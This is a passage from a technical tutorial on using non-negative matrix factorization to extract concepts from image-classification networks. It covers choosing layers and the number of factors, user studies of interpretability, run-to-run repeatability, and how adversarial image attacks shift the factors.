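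The tree's two factorizations use different layers with different channels, so the directions of the sub-concepts don't add up to the direction of their parent. The second factorization is connected to the first only through the crops, and it describes everything that recurs in them. If most parachute crops include sky, one of the "sub-concepts" may be sky, even if sky contributed nothing to the parent.

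To find out whether sub-concepts are more coherent than concepts, Fel and colleagues tested 73 people, 36 of whom worked in machine learning. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and tried to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the other, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept, and chose the group that suited it better.

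| Result | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Significance of the difference | p = 0.18 | p = 0.043 |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Each participant judged 15 sets of each kind in the first task. Across both groups, the share of correct answers rose from 65.6% to 70.9%. Only the difference for non-experts was statistically significant. Concepts from the late layer were already fairly coherent, so merging doesn't make most of them incoherent.

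The preference for sub-concepts is much clearer (p < 0.001 in both groups) but less informative, because a crop will usually seem to fit better in a small group of similar crops than in the larger group that contains it, however the small group was formed. Neither task shows that the earlier layer was necessary. Factorizing the same 10% of crops again at the late layer might have split them just as well, because the faint differences between canopy and harness would matter more without the other crops. A user can easily try this first, with the advantage that all the directions stay in one space.

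### Following a concept through the layers

Recent work has mostly moved from choosing one layer to linking several. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* finds concepts by clustering image segments separately at each layer. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) objects that such concepts don't match the network's own structure, which makes it hard to tell where a concept first appears. It instead traces strongly connected neurons from layer to layer. This locates a concept more precisely, but goes back to analyzing single channels, which factorization was meant to replace.

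*ConceptFlow* (2025) measures how concepts in one layer lead to concepts in the next. In a network that reads handwritten digits, "has vertical stroke" and "has curve" led to "has cornered shape", and from there to the digit 7. Averaged over all concepts, the links pointed more to high-level concepts in deeper layers, consistent with the usual view that deeper layers represent higher-level concepts.

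Looking at only one layer can be misleading. In the graph in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, a "red" concept in an early layer contributed to a "bird chest" concept in a later layer for the house finch. Someone who factorized only the later layer might name the factor "chest" and overlook that the colour mattered.

These methods use clustering or individual neurons instead of NMF, but the check in the last of these papers would also work for CRAFT's trees. It removes one concept from the earlier layer's reconstruction, runs only the part of the network between the two layers, and measures how much the later concept weakens. If removing "sky" hardly changes the coefficient of the parent concept, "parachute", then sky accompanies that concept but is not a component of it.

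### Where to start and when to move

The table suggests starting points for the two networks.

| Purpose | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a class score into concepts | conv5_4 (weights only approximate) | layer4.2 |
| Marking parts in pictures | conv5_4 | layer3.5, or layer4.2 with larger pictures |
| Finding textures and materials | conv3_4 or conv4_4 | end of layer2 |
| Splitting an unclear concept | the same crops at conv4_4 | the same crops at layer3.5 |
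| Tracing how a concept forms | last layer of each block | last block of each stage |

The layer is probably too early if most factors follow colour, texture or edge direction across unrelated objects. A typical example is a grey factor that covers an elephant, a road and a cloud. One or two factors of this simple kind among many recognizable parts are not a problem. Nearly identical factors for similar classes, such as the malamute and the husky, are another sign that the layer is too early.

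A layer that is too late produces factors whose strongest crops have little in common except the class. Several heat maps may also cover the same central blob, or two parts that are far apart in the picture may stay in one factor even after the user adds more factors. These problems can occur because the layer has merged the parts or because its grid is too coarse, and the remedies differ. Enlarging the pictures to 448 × 448 pixels gives layer4 of ResNet-50 a 14 × 14 grid without changing the layer. If the parts now separate, the grid was probably the problem, although the network may also respond differently to objects at twice their usual size. If they stay together, the user can try the previous stage next.

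## Choosing the number of factors

The layer determines which patterns are available, and the rank k determines how many of them NMF can separate. NMF merges parts if k is too small, and splits a part into pieces or uses the extra factors for background if k is too large.

The earlier example of ears and trunks, with activations (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3) at four positions, illustrates this. With k = 1, the best direction is about (0.73, 0.51, 0.46), a blend of ear and trunk that leaves 27% of the squared activation unexplained. With k = 2, NMF recovers both parts exactly. With k = 3, the error is still zero, but NMF can use the ear's direction twice and split the ear's coefficients between the two copies in any way. One heat map might then mark some of the ears and another the rest, although nothing in the activations distinguishes them.

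### Why the factors change with k

Adding a component to PCA leaves the existing ones unchanged. NMF fits all its factors together, so raising k by one can change every factor. In the example, the blended direction is replaced at k = 2 by an ear direction 28 degrees away from it and a trunk direction 53 degrees away.

In *Nested Nonnegative Cone Analysis*, Zhang, Lu and Marron show that even the space spanned by the directions can change with the number of directions. For six points in three dimensions, the best single direction was 4.96 degrees outside the plane of the best two. In 100 such random data sets, the angle averaged 3.8 degrees, reached almost 17 and was never zero. It stayed below 5 degrees in further simulations with 10 to 10,000 dimensions. The data were random numbers, not activations, but the results suggest that the space changes only a little, and that factors change mainly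 because NMF divides it differently.

With ordinary NMF, a user who changes k has to match the new directions to the old ones or name the factors again. The three statisticians propose a method that starts from the highest rank and works down, so that each solution lies inside the previous one. Its reconstructions are non-negative but its factors need not be, so the activations can no longer be read as sums of parts.

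### A gymnast, elephants and motorbikes

Collins and colleagues raised k, the number of factors, step by step on several sets of photographs. The table lists the parts each factor covered, with semicolons between factors.

| k | Gymnast | Elephants | Motorbikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole body | whole animal | wheel |
| 2 | torso, waist; arms, legs, head | torso, back, head; torso, legs | wheel; person |
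| 3 | torso, waist; arms, head; legs | back, head; torso; legs | wheel; headlight; wheel |
| 4 | torso, waist; torso, arms, head; legs; beam | torso, back, head; head; torso; legs | wheel; person; wheel; background |

For the gymnast, one factor covers most of the body, two separate the midsection from the limbs, three separate the arms from the legs, and a fourth marks the beam. Collins and colleagues conclude that the network's feature space is hierarchical, in that the cluster for the body contains a cluster for the limbs, which in turn contains clusters for the arms and legs.

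The other columns fit this description less well. The elephants' factor for torso, back and head loses the torso at k = 3 and regains it at k = 4, alongside separate factors for the head and the torso. The motorbikes have a factor for people at k = 2, but it is gone at k = 3, where two of the three factors cover the tops and bottoms of the wheels. In a hierarchy, a group that has split off should not vanish at the next split. The factor for people returns at k = 4, where Collins and colleagues describe it as emerging, although their results also list it at k = 2.

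The 50% labelling rule may exaggerate these changes, because a shift from 49% to 51% of the torso adds a label even though the factor is nearly the same.

Even the gymnast example is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because Collins and colleagues fitted each k separately, and finer divisions can fit inside coarser ones by chance. Suppose a clustering method divides points spread evenly along a line. Two clusters divide the line into halves, and three divide it into thirds, with the middle third overlapping both halves. Four clusters divide it into quarters, which fit exactly inside the halves even though the points form no groups.

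A better test would check whether the limb map at k = 2 is close to a non-negative sum of the arm and leg maps at k = 3, and whether the same splits occur in other photographs of gymnasts. Factorizing only the limb positions would not help, because that produces a tree for any data. The published results do show that the network's activations for arms and legs differ enough for NMF to separate them, which is a weaker but still useful claim.

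### Why published values range from 3 to 50

When Collins and colleagues compared layers by average IoU on the iCoseg images, the best k was between 3 and 5, depending on the network, layer and images.

That figure depends heavily on the outlines. Suppose one factor matches a leg perfectly, with an IoU of 100%. If a higher k replaces it with one factor for the thigh, covering 60% of the leg, and one for the lower leg, covering 40%, the average falls to 50%, although both new factors are correct. Collins and colleagues give a similar example. Their results for each of the five photo sets list only three to five different part names, not counting background, so the best k is about the number of parts someone outlined.

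Measures based on the network's output lead to much larger numbers of factors. In experiments on invertible concept-based explanations, Zhang and colleagues found that fidelity kept improving as they increased the number of factors per class from 5 to 50. For FACE, Bhusal and colleagues tested the same range on ResNet-34 with two scores. The deletion score is high if accuracy falls quickly as they remove the most important concepts, and the insertion score is high if accuracy recovers quickly as they put those concepts back. On ImageNet and COCO, both scores rose sharply up to 25 factors and then levelled off. FACE uses 25 factors in practice, as CRAFT does.

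The levelling off may come partly from how the deletion score is calculated. Suppose the network always fails once it has lost its two most important concepts, whatever k is. Those two are 40% of 5 concepts but only 8% of 25. If the score is the area above a curve of accuracy against the share of concepts removed, it is 0.70 for 5 concepts, 0.94 for 25 and 0.97 for 50. The score also rises sharply and then levels off here, even though the network depends on the same two concepts throughout. Plotting accuracy against the number of concepts removed would avoid the problem.

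Bhusal and colleagues also report that explanations become sparser as k grows, with a few concepts accounting for most of the importance. They measure sparsity with the Gini index, whose maximum for k concepts is 1 − 1/k. This maximum rises from 0.80 for 5 concepts to 0.96 for 25, so part of the improvement may be arithmetic too.

The recommendations differ mainly because IoU and fidelity measure different things. IoU measures how well factors match parts that people labelled, so it drops when a factor marks something else. Fidelity is the degree to which the factorization preserves the network's output. A factor for fur texture or a blurred background can help preserve that output even if it matches no labelled part, and an extra factor rarely lowers fidelity. Three factors may therefore be right for dividing a horse into head, body and legs but far too few to explain why the network classified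 the image as a horse.

The variety of the pictures also matters. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks on 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. They factorized similarities between pictures, rather than activations, with ranks from 10 to 200. They chose 50 and report that the rank hardly affected their main results.

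### Error curves and fidelity targets

The simplest selection method plots the relative reconstruction error,

E(k) = ‖A − HW‖² / ‖A‖²,

and looks for an elbow, the point after which extra factors bring little improvement. For the ears and trunks, the error falls from 27% to zero at k = 2, so the elbow is obvious. Real data often have none. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) describes an error that fell steadily from k = 2 to k = 10 without a sharp bend.

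Comparing the real data with shuffled data makes the method less subjective. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Tunnell, DeBruine and Carrier, 2024) describes a procedure in which the user also factorizes a randomly rearranged copy of A and stops raising k when the error for the real data no longer falls faster than the error for the copy. For feature maps, this will probably suggest too many factors, because shuffling also destroys the similarity between positions with overlapping windows. The error for the real data can therefore keep falling faster long after the factors have stopped describing parts.

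With a fidelity target, the user chooses the number of factors k by the error in the network's class scores rather than the error in the reconstructed activations. The user sets a limit t and takes the smallest k at which the relative error of the class scores is at most t.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a program could set k, the number of factors, from a fidelity target, though they don't test a particular rule. The threshold t is arbitrary but has a clear meaning, such as "scores within 10% on average". Using label agreement as the target is riskier, since even one factor can preserve the label if all the pictures come from one class. Meeting a fidelity target also doesn't show that anyone can recognize the factors.

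### Agreement between repeated runs

If k is too high, the extra factors tend to fit noise, and different runs fit it differently. This suggests repeating the factorization with other starting values or other data, matching the factors, and averaging their similarity:

S(k) = average of cos(Wⱼ, W′ⱼ) over all factors j and all repetitions,

where W′ⱼ is the factor matched to Wⱼ and the cosine is 1 for identical directions. The user then chooses a k just before S(k) drops.

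Kim, Kodani and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment*. Their matrix held attendance at 92 library events by 39 categories of visitor, and they refitted the factorization with one year left out at a time. They also measured the error in reconstructing the missing year from the remaining years' directions. Going from two factors to three reduced that error by 41.9%, and a fourth reduced it by another 13.3%. The average similarity was 0.9992 with three factors and 0.9727 with four, so they chose three.

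However, a high average similarity can hide one unstable factor. With four factors, an average of 0.9727 could mean that three are perfectly stable and the fourth averages only 0.89, so it is better to check each factor's similarity separately. With pictures, the user would leave out a group of photographs instead of a year.

NMFk, described in *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026), factorizes many randomly perturbed copies of the matrix and looks for a number of factors, k, at which the solutions agree.

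Older methods record how often two rows of A have the same strongest factor. One such measure, cophenetic correlation, is computed from a table with a row and a column for each row of A, which means 3.6 billion entries for 60,000 crops. Tunnell and colleagues also found the measure erratic at higher ranks, and whether a dip looks like a real drop depends on how many ranks the user plots.

Their own method measures how much the error at each entry of A varies between random starts, using the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), and averages this over all entries. Low averages at certain ranks suggest several useful values of k instead of one. But two runs can have identical errors and different factors. For the positions (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6), where ear and trunk always occur together, many pairs of directions reproduce the data exactly, so this measure would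 be zero even if the runs found completely different directions.

High agreement between runs is a reason to trust that a factor will recur, but it doesn't show that k is large enough, because a factor that merges several parts can also be perfectly stable. At k = 1, for example, nearly every run finds the same blend of ear and trunk.

### Predicting hidden activations

Another approach is to hide some entries of A, fit H and W to the rest, and check how well the product predicts the hidden ones. Let M be a matrix with a 1 for each hidden entry and a 0 everywhere else, and let ∘ stand for multiplying two matrices entry by entry. The error is

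E(k) = ‖M ∘ (A − HW)‖² / ‖M‖²,

which is the average squared error per hidden entry. The best k is the one with the lowest error.

For example, suppose the third number in (2, 2, 3) is hidden. With the ear and trunk directions, fitting the two visible numbers takes one unit of each, which correctly predicts 3. With the single blended direction, the prediction is about 1.4. Unlike the ordinary reconstruction error, the error on hidden entries can rise again when k is too high, because factors that fit chance patterns in the visible entries predict the hidden ones badly.

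The method is slow because each row and column needs a separate calculation for its missing entries. One step for 60,000 crops, 512 channels and 25 factors takes about 25 times as many multiplications as usual, according to Tunnell and colleagues' formulas.

Because the windows overlap, the positions next to a randomly hidden entry reveal much of what it contains, which again favours too many factors. Holding out whole pictures is safer. But if the user then fits the coefficients to all the channels of those pictures, the error will usually keep falling as k rises, because more factors can fit any picture more closely.

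In *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (2009), Owen and Perry leave out rows and columns together. A simple variant for feature maps is to learn W from one set of pictures, find the coefficients for new pictures from half the channels, and predict the other half. This takes little more computation than ordinary NMF. Owen and Perry warn that a factor is harder to detect if it is almost entirely zeros, so a small part such as an aircraft wheel may hardly affect the result. Tunnell and colleagues left Owen and Perry's method out of a comparison because earlier researchers had found its results unclear or unstable.

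### Class labels and penalties

Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, built an image classifier that works with NMF concepts and the relations between them. To choose k, they tried every value from 6 to 16 and took the one with the highest

Score(k) = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ)/k − λPₖ.

Dⱼ is the share of the most common class among the 10% of image patches in which concept j is strongest. Pₖ is a penalty for covering the classes unevenly, and it counts only concepts with a D of at least 0.6. The value of λ is 1.

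The score needs labels for at least two classes, because with a single class every D is 1. It also favours concepts that distinguish classes over concepts that people recognize, which suits a classifier but not a search for parts. In one test, Hossain and colleagues separate ambulances from recreational vehicles. A factor that marks wheels perfectly in both would have a D of about 0.5, while a vague factor that occurs only in ambulances would have a D of 1.

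The selected number of concepts varies a lot. For the same collection of skin photographs, selecting by the score gave 6, 9 or 16 concepts, depending on the network. Three of the twelve selected values lie at one end of the range searched, so a wider search might have given different answers.

A penalty can also build the choice into the factorization, as in *Automatic Model-Order Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Column ℓ₂,₀ Regularization* (2026). In its simplest form, such a method starts with more factors than necessary and minimizes

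‖A − HW‖² + λ × (number of factors that are not zero).

At the best solution, each remaining factor reduces the squared error by at least λ. The user must choose λ instead of k, which is no easier without an independent estimate of the noise.

No method works best everywhere. *Whole body dynamic PET kernel reconstruction using nonnegative matrix factorization features* (2025), a study of medical scans, reports that no method it tried was reliable alone and combines several in a weighted score. The weights were set by trial and error, so the combination still depends on judgment.

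### Choosing k for parts and for explanations

To divide an object into a few parts:

1. Count the parts wanted and add one or two factors for the background, unless object masks are available.
2. Factorize with this k, and with values from two below to three above it, using several random starts for each.
3. Apply the directions to pictures that were not in the factorization, and look at the heat maps.
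4. Take the smallest k at which every wanted part has a factor of its own.

If one part is still split at that k, it is better to merge its factors than to lower k, which might also merge other parts. The user can merge the factors by scaling their directions to equal length and then adding their heat maps. There is no equally simple way to separate two parts that share a factor.

To explain how a network recognizes a class:

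1. Set aside some pictures, and decide in advance how large an error in the class score is acceptable.
2. Factorize the rest with k = 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, with several random starts each.
3. Measure the score error and the divergence of the probabilities on the pictures set aside, and compare both with the result of replacing every picture's activations by the class average.
4. Take the smallest k that meets the target. If none does, take the value after which the improvement is smaller than the variation between starts.
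5. Repeat the analysis with five more and five fewer factors, and keep only the conclusions that hold for all three.

Twenty-five concepts are a lot to read, but their contributions to a score are additive, so the user can display the five or six largest and sum the rest into one remainder.

One sign that k is too high is a pair of nearly identical directions, such as two with a cosine above 0.95. NMF can then move coefficients from one to the other with almost no change in reconstruction error, so differences between their heat maps mean little. The cat pictures of Collins and colleagues are worth checking for this, because three of the four factors at k = 4 are labelled as parts of the head and neck.

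Another sign is a factor that is active in only one image. The user can check for this by computing the share of the factor's squared coefficients that comes from its strongest image. In a set of 100 images, an evenly distributed factor has a share of 1%, while a factor with a share of 60% mostly describes a single image. Such a factor may still be worth examining if the aim is to find unusual cases, like the astronaut that a network mistook for a shovel.

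A factor may be unstable, meaning that it doesn't reappear when the user changes the starting values or leaves out some pictures. If only one factor is unstable, the others can still be sound, and it is enough to leave that one unnamed. If several are unstable, probably either k is too high or the set has too few pictures in which the parts occur separately.

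## Testing whether concepts are understandable and repeatable

Before calling a factor a concept, a user has to test whether people recognize what it marks and whether the factorization finds it again. Both tests are needed because people may not understand a factor that reappears in every run, and may recognize one, such as an elephant's ear, that disappears with a different random start.

### Matching and naming concepts

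Zhang and colleagues tested how well people understand the factors of ICE. They recruited 157 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The study compared NMF, k-means and PCA in three settings: ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, Inception-V3 on ImageNet pictures, and ResNet-50 on CUB's bird pictures. Each participant saw one method in one setting, so there were nine groups of about 17 people.

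In each trial, the participant saw a picture with one concept highlighted, next to five rows of example pictures. Each row showed a different concept from the same class, and the participant had to find the row that matched the highlighted region. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The participant then described each of the five concepts in one or two words. Each participant completed five practice trials and 15 test trials, then answered a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations.

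The table gives the percentage of correct matches and the p-value for the difference between NMF and k-means.

| Network and pictures | NMF | k-means | PCA | NMF against k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 | p = 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 | p = 0.019 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 | p = 1.00 |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001), but it beat k-means significantly only on Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as those from clustering. The results are compatible with that, though a nonsignificant difference between groups of 17 people doesn't show that two methods are equal. The p-values include a correction for three comparisons. Without it, NMF's eight-point lead over k-means on ResNet-50 and ImageNet would have a p-value of about 0.05, so it may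 well be real. NMF had almost no lead on the bird images.

The results for the names were weaker. Zhang and colleagues converted the descriptions into word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together, and measured how similar different people's descriptions were. NMF scored 0.59, 0.57 and 0.70 in the three settings, k-means 0.56, 0.53 and 0.70, and PCA 0.52, 0.49 and 0.59. Only PCA's lower score on the birds was significant. The measure is also fairly crude. For example, "beak" and "wing" have similar vectors, even though two people who chose them would disagree about the concept.

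Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, so users should test their interpretation of a factor even when they feel sure of it. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts matched only 37.8% of them correctly but reported a confidence of 78.3%, about the same as for NMF. On Inception-V3, they were more confident with PCA than with NMF (76.0% against 69.3%), even though they got far fewer right with PCA.

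### What made the matching easier

For each target concept, Zhang and colleagues chose a picture from the 10% of test pictures that activated it most strongly. This avoids asking people to find a tail in a picture that doesn't show one, but the accuracies therefore describe each concept's clearest cases. The same factor may be weaker and harder to recognize in an ordinary picture. The example rows also showed only the pictures with the strongest activations, so a participant could often match similar colours or textures without knowing what else the factor responds to.

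The test also used only five of each class's ten factors as candidates, those with the highest weights for the class. Each setting used only 20 classes with one target each, so a few unusually easy or hard targets could shift a method's average. The significance tests apparently account for differences between people but not between concepts.

The researchers dropped participants who scored below 20%. In 15 trials, this would remove about 40% of people who guessed every time, and the remaining guessers would average 27%. Since more people have to guess when the concepts are hard to recognize, this rule probably raised PCA's score more than NMF's.

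### Factors against single channels

A larger study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), compared NMF with reading channels one at a time in ResNet-50 and VGG-16. It included three experiments with 481 participants in total. In each trial of the first experiment, people saw nine pictures that strongly activated a channel or factor and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the strongly activating ones.

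To get comparable factors, the researchers started from 80 channels in each network. For each channel, they collected the 300 pictures that activated it most, used CRAFT to factorize that layer's activations into ten factors, and kept the factor that was most often the strongest. Across the experiments, people recognized a common pattern more reliably with factors than with channels, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

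This supports the original reason for factorizing, which was that mixtures of channels are better units than single channels. But it applies only to the most widespread factor in each set of ten, and the other nine may be less coherent. The strongly activating pictures came from each factor's top 150, which is a broader selection than the five examples per concept that Zhang and colleagues used but still far from typical.

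Colin and colleagues also found that the choice of unit can change a comparison between networks. ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than VGG-16, but this showed only when they compared factors instead of single channels. ResNet-50's factors are spread over more channels, so judging it by single channels puts it at a disadvantage.

### Predicting what the network will do

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people understand a network well enough to predict its decisions. Participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without an explanation. They did this three times and could look back at the pictures they had studied. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who had seen only pictures and predictions, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

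The test had three scenarios. In one, people had to discover a bias in a network that separated huskies from wolves. In another, a network classified leaves by features that untrained people find hard to see. The third was about a network's mistakes in telling kit foxes from red foxes. The table also includes ACE and, for each scenario, the best of six attribution methods, which highlight influential pixels without dividing them into concepts.

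| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best attribution method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, CRAFT raised the average accuracy from about 62% to 94%. For leaves it rose from 75% to 86%, only slightly higher than with the best attribution methods. For foxes it fell from 60% to 52%, close to guessing. None of the methods beat the baseline for foxes, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario needs more work. The methods may have failed there because both kinds of fox have the same parts, so knowing that a network detects ears and fur doesn't tell a person which fox it will choose.

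The groups were small, with 22 to 32 people per scenario for ACE and for each version of CRAFT. The paper lists new participants only for these three conditions, so the baseline and attribution scores evidently come from the earlier study that introduced the test, and differences between the two sets of people could explain some of the gap in scores. CRAFT's display also ranks the concepts by importance, so the gains come from CRAFT as a whole, and NMF's contribution is unknown.

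### When concepts misled people

An independent study had a much worse result. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, argue that matching pictures to concepts is too simple a task to show what people learn about a model. They drew two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, colour and block shape were also related to the kind of animal, while background and posture were not. Because the researchers controlled every attribute, they could change one at a time and measure how much the network relied on it.

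Participants then judged which of five attributes the network used. People who saw the concepts were right 32% of the time, compared with 81% for people who saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the network's score. Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled the people who saw them. Only 19% of the concept group correctly called the background irrelevant.

The researchers adapted ICE to a network with negative activations and dropped the non-negativity constraint, so this study does not test NMF directly. Even the five concepts they selected correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). But part of the problem would also affect NMF, because a heat map shows only location, and an animal's colour, shape and posture all occur in the same place. One participant complained that every picture had at least the entire animal highlighted, so the display could not show whether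 the legs mattered.

To separate such attributes, a user has to change one while keeping the others fixed, for example by recolouring the animal. If the factor's coefficient hardly changes, the factor probably doesn't represent the colour.

### Comparing two runs

To compare two runs, a program computes the cosine between every direction in one run and every direction in the other. It then finds the one-to-one matching with the smallest average distance:

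D = (1/k) · min over π of Σⱼ [1 − cos(Wⱼ, W′π(j))],

where π(j) is the factor in the second run that the matching assigns to factor j. D is zero if both runs find the same directions, and it equals one minus the average similarity used for choosing the rank. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching quickly.

The matching has to be one to one. Suppose one run finds the ear, (2, 1, 0), and the trunk, (0, 1, 3), while another finds two versions of the ear, (2, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 0). If we match each direction in the second run to its nearest neighbour in the first, the average distance is 0.008 and the runs look almost identical. With one-to-one matching, one of the ears has to be paired with the trunk, and D rises to 0.41.

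Changing only the starting values between runs shows whether the algorithm reaches different solutions for the same data. Changing the pictures shows whether a factor depends on particular pictures. To separate these effects, a user can draw several random subsets of the pictures and run the algorithm from several random starts on each. If D averages 0.15 between runs on the same subset and 0.16 between runs on different subsets, nearly all the variation comes from the starts. If the averages are 0.02 and 0.16, nearly all of it comes from the pictures.

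Starting every run from the same point can make a method look more repeatable than it is. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reported more stable concepts from a sparse autoencoder whose directions are averages of representative data points. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that every run had started from the same k-means centres, so the directions agreed perfectly before training. With random starts on a small language model, the archetypal autoencoder ended with a distance of about 0.35 between runs, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

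A test of NMF's repeatability should use random starts, even if the final analysis uses NNDSVD. Two different subsets of pictures usually have similar largest terms in their singular value decompositions, so NNDSVD starts both runs in nearly the same place.

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues mention that NMF may have more than one solution, but they were reassured by the low variance between their runs. They ran it with five random seeds and measured how much the changes in class score varied between runs as they removed or added concepts. Two runs can produce similar score changes with different factors, so this does not test whether the same concept directions recur.

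### How small a distance has to be

A small D is less impressive for NMF than it seems. Non-negative vectors can't point in opposite directions, so even unrelated ones have a positive cosine. If the entries of two long vectors are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, their cosine is about 0.75. If a random half of each vector's entries are zero, the cosine is about 0.38. Random vectors with both positive and negative entries have a cosine near zero.

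Brzozowski and Chung describe a related problem with k-means. When all the data lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, so do the cluster centres. For example, the centres (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 because they share a large first entry. After subtracting their average, the cosine is −1. For k-means centres in the vision network DINOv2, the average cosine between different centres was 0.298 before subtracting the average of the data and almost exactly zero afterwards.

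A user can allow for this by also measuring the distance between the elephant factors and those of an unrelated class, such as teapots, in the same layer. If D is 0.10 between two elephant runs and 0.50 between elephants and teapots, the elephant factors clearly recur. If the second distance is only 0.12, the small D between runs is weak evidence that they recur.

Another option is to apply the directions from both runs to the same new pictures and correlate the coefficients of the matched factors. Correlation subtracts each factor's average and directly measures whether the two heat maps are strong in the same places.

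### PCA, k-means and NMF on five measures

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on the last layers of EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. Each table cell lists the networks' results in that order, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
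| Sparsity | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Stability | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distribution distance | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Implausibility | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

Lower values are better for every measure except sparsity. To measure stability, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched them one to one and compared the matched pairs by cosine. They call the result a similarity, but they count lower values as better, so the table must show a distance.

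The definition of sparsity also seems to conflict with the table. Fel and colleagues define it as the share of coefficients that are not zero. For k-means that share is 1/k, because each row has a single nonzero coefficient, so the table's value of 0.95 would be impossible with more than one cluster. The numbers make sense if sparsity is instead the share of coefficients that are zero. In that case, 0.95 implies about 20 concepts per class, and NMF uses roughly 6 to 11 of them for each row of A.

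The distribution distance measures how far the set of reconstructions is from the set of original activations. It is the smallest average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Implausibility measures how far a single reconstruction is from the nearest real activations. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For instance, a k-means centre is usually close to some real activations, but 20 centres cannot reproduce the variety of the data.

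Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is a compromise between PCA and k-means. The first three measures support this. NMF reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA, with an error 0.02 to 0.03 higher, and its stability is closer to that of k-means. On the last two measures, the methods' ranking varies between networks. NMF has the best distribution distance on EfficientNetV2 but ties for the worst on ResNet-50, and its implausibility equals that of k-means on two networks.

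The stability figures probably exaggerate the differences between methods. The cluster centres for a class all lie near that class's average, so their cosines are high even when they represent different concepts. NMF's vectors have no negative entries, which also raises their cosines. PCA has neither advantage, and if two of its components explain nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate both within the plane they span. A comparison with unrelated classes would show how much of PCA's large distance reflects real instability.

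NMF is therefore a reasonable compromise on these measures. In the matching task, however, it came first in all three settings, sometimes with k-means close behind.

### How factors shift when someone attacks the pictures

An adversarial attack changes a picture slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues used ICE to study how such attacks affect a network's concepts. They took 50 pictures from each of eight classes, attacked them in several ways on five networks, and factorized the activations for the clean and attacked pictures separately. They matched the factors by how much their heat maps overlapped.

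In one example, two attacks altered images of fire trucks so that ResNet-18 would classify them as taxis. The factor for the windshield still existed afterwards, but it marked somewhat different areas and had different top examples. The weight of a factor for the bottom of the cabin changed from −7.61 to −24.97 under one attack and −27.45 under the other. The stronger attack also produced a new factor that nobody could interpret. Under the weaker attack, every factor still had a recognizable counterpart, but the rank correlation between the old and new order of importance was only 0.6.

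Some of this change reflects a real change in the activations. The attacks aim to change the network's answer, and in the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3 the cosine similarity between clean and attacked activations fell to about 0.2, so a faithful factorization should change too. But two factorizations of clean fire trucks might also differ, especially with only 50 pictures, and the paper doesn't compare two such factorizations as a control. The attack that changed the pictures least also changed the fewest factors, which suggests that the attacks caused at least part of the shift. Applying the factors from the clean pictures to the attacked ones would separate a change in the coefficients from a change in the factors.

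Mikriukov and colleagues also factorized the increases in activation caused by an attack into three factors. Adding one or two of these to the clean activations was often enough to reproduce the attack. Attacks aimed at the same class used similar directions, even when they started from images of a truck, an animal or a piece of fruit. A direction can therefore have a strong and repeatable effect on a network without corresponding to a visible part of the image.

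### Recognizing a bad factor

Most failures leave visible signs, though not always in the pictures a program shows first.

| Failure | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
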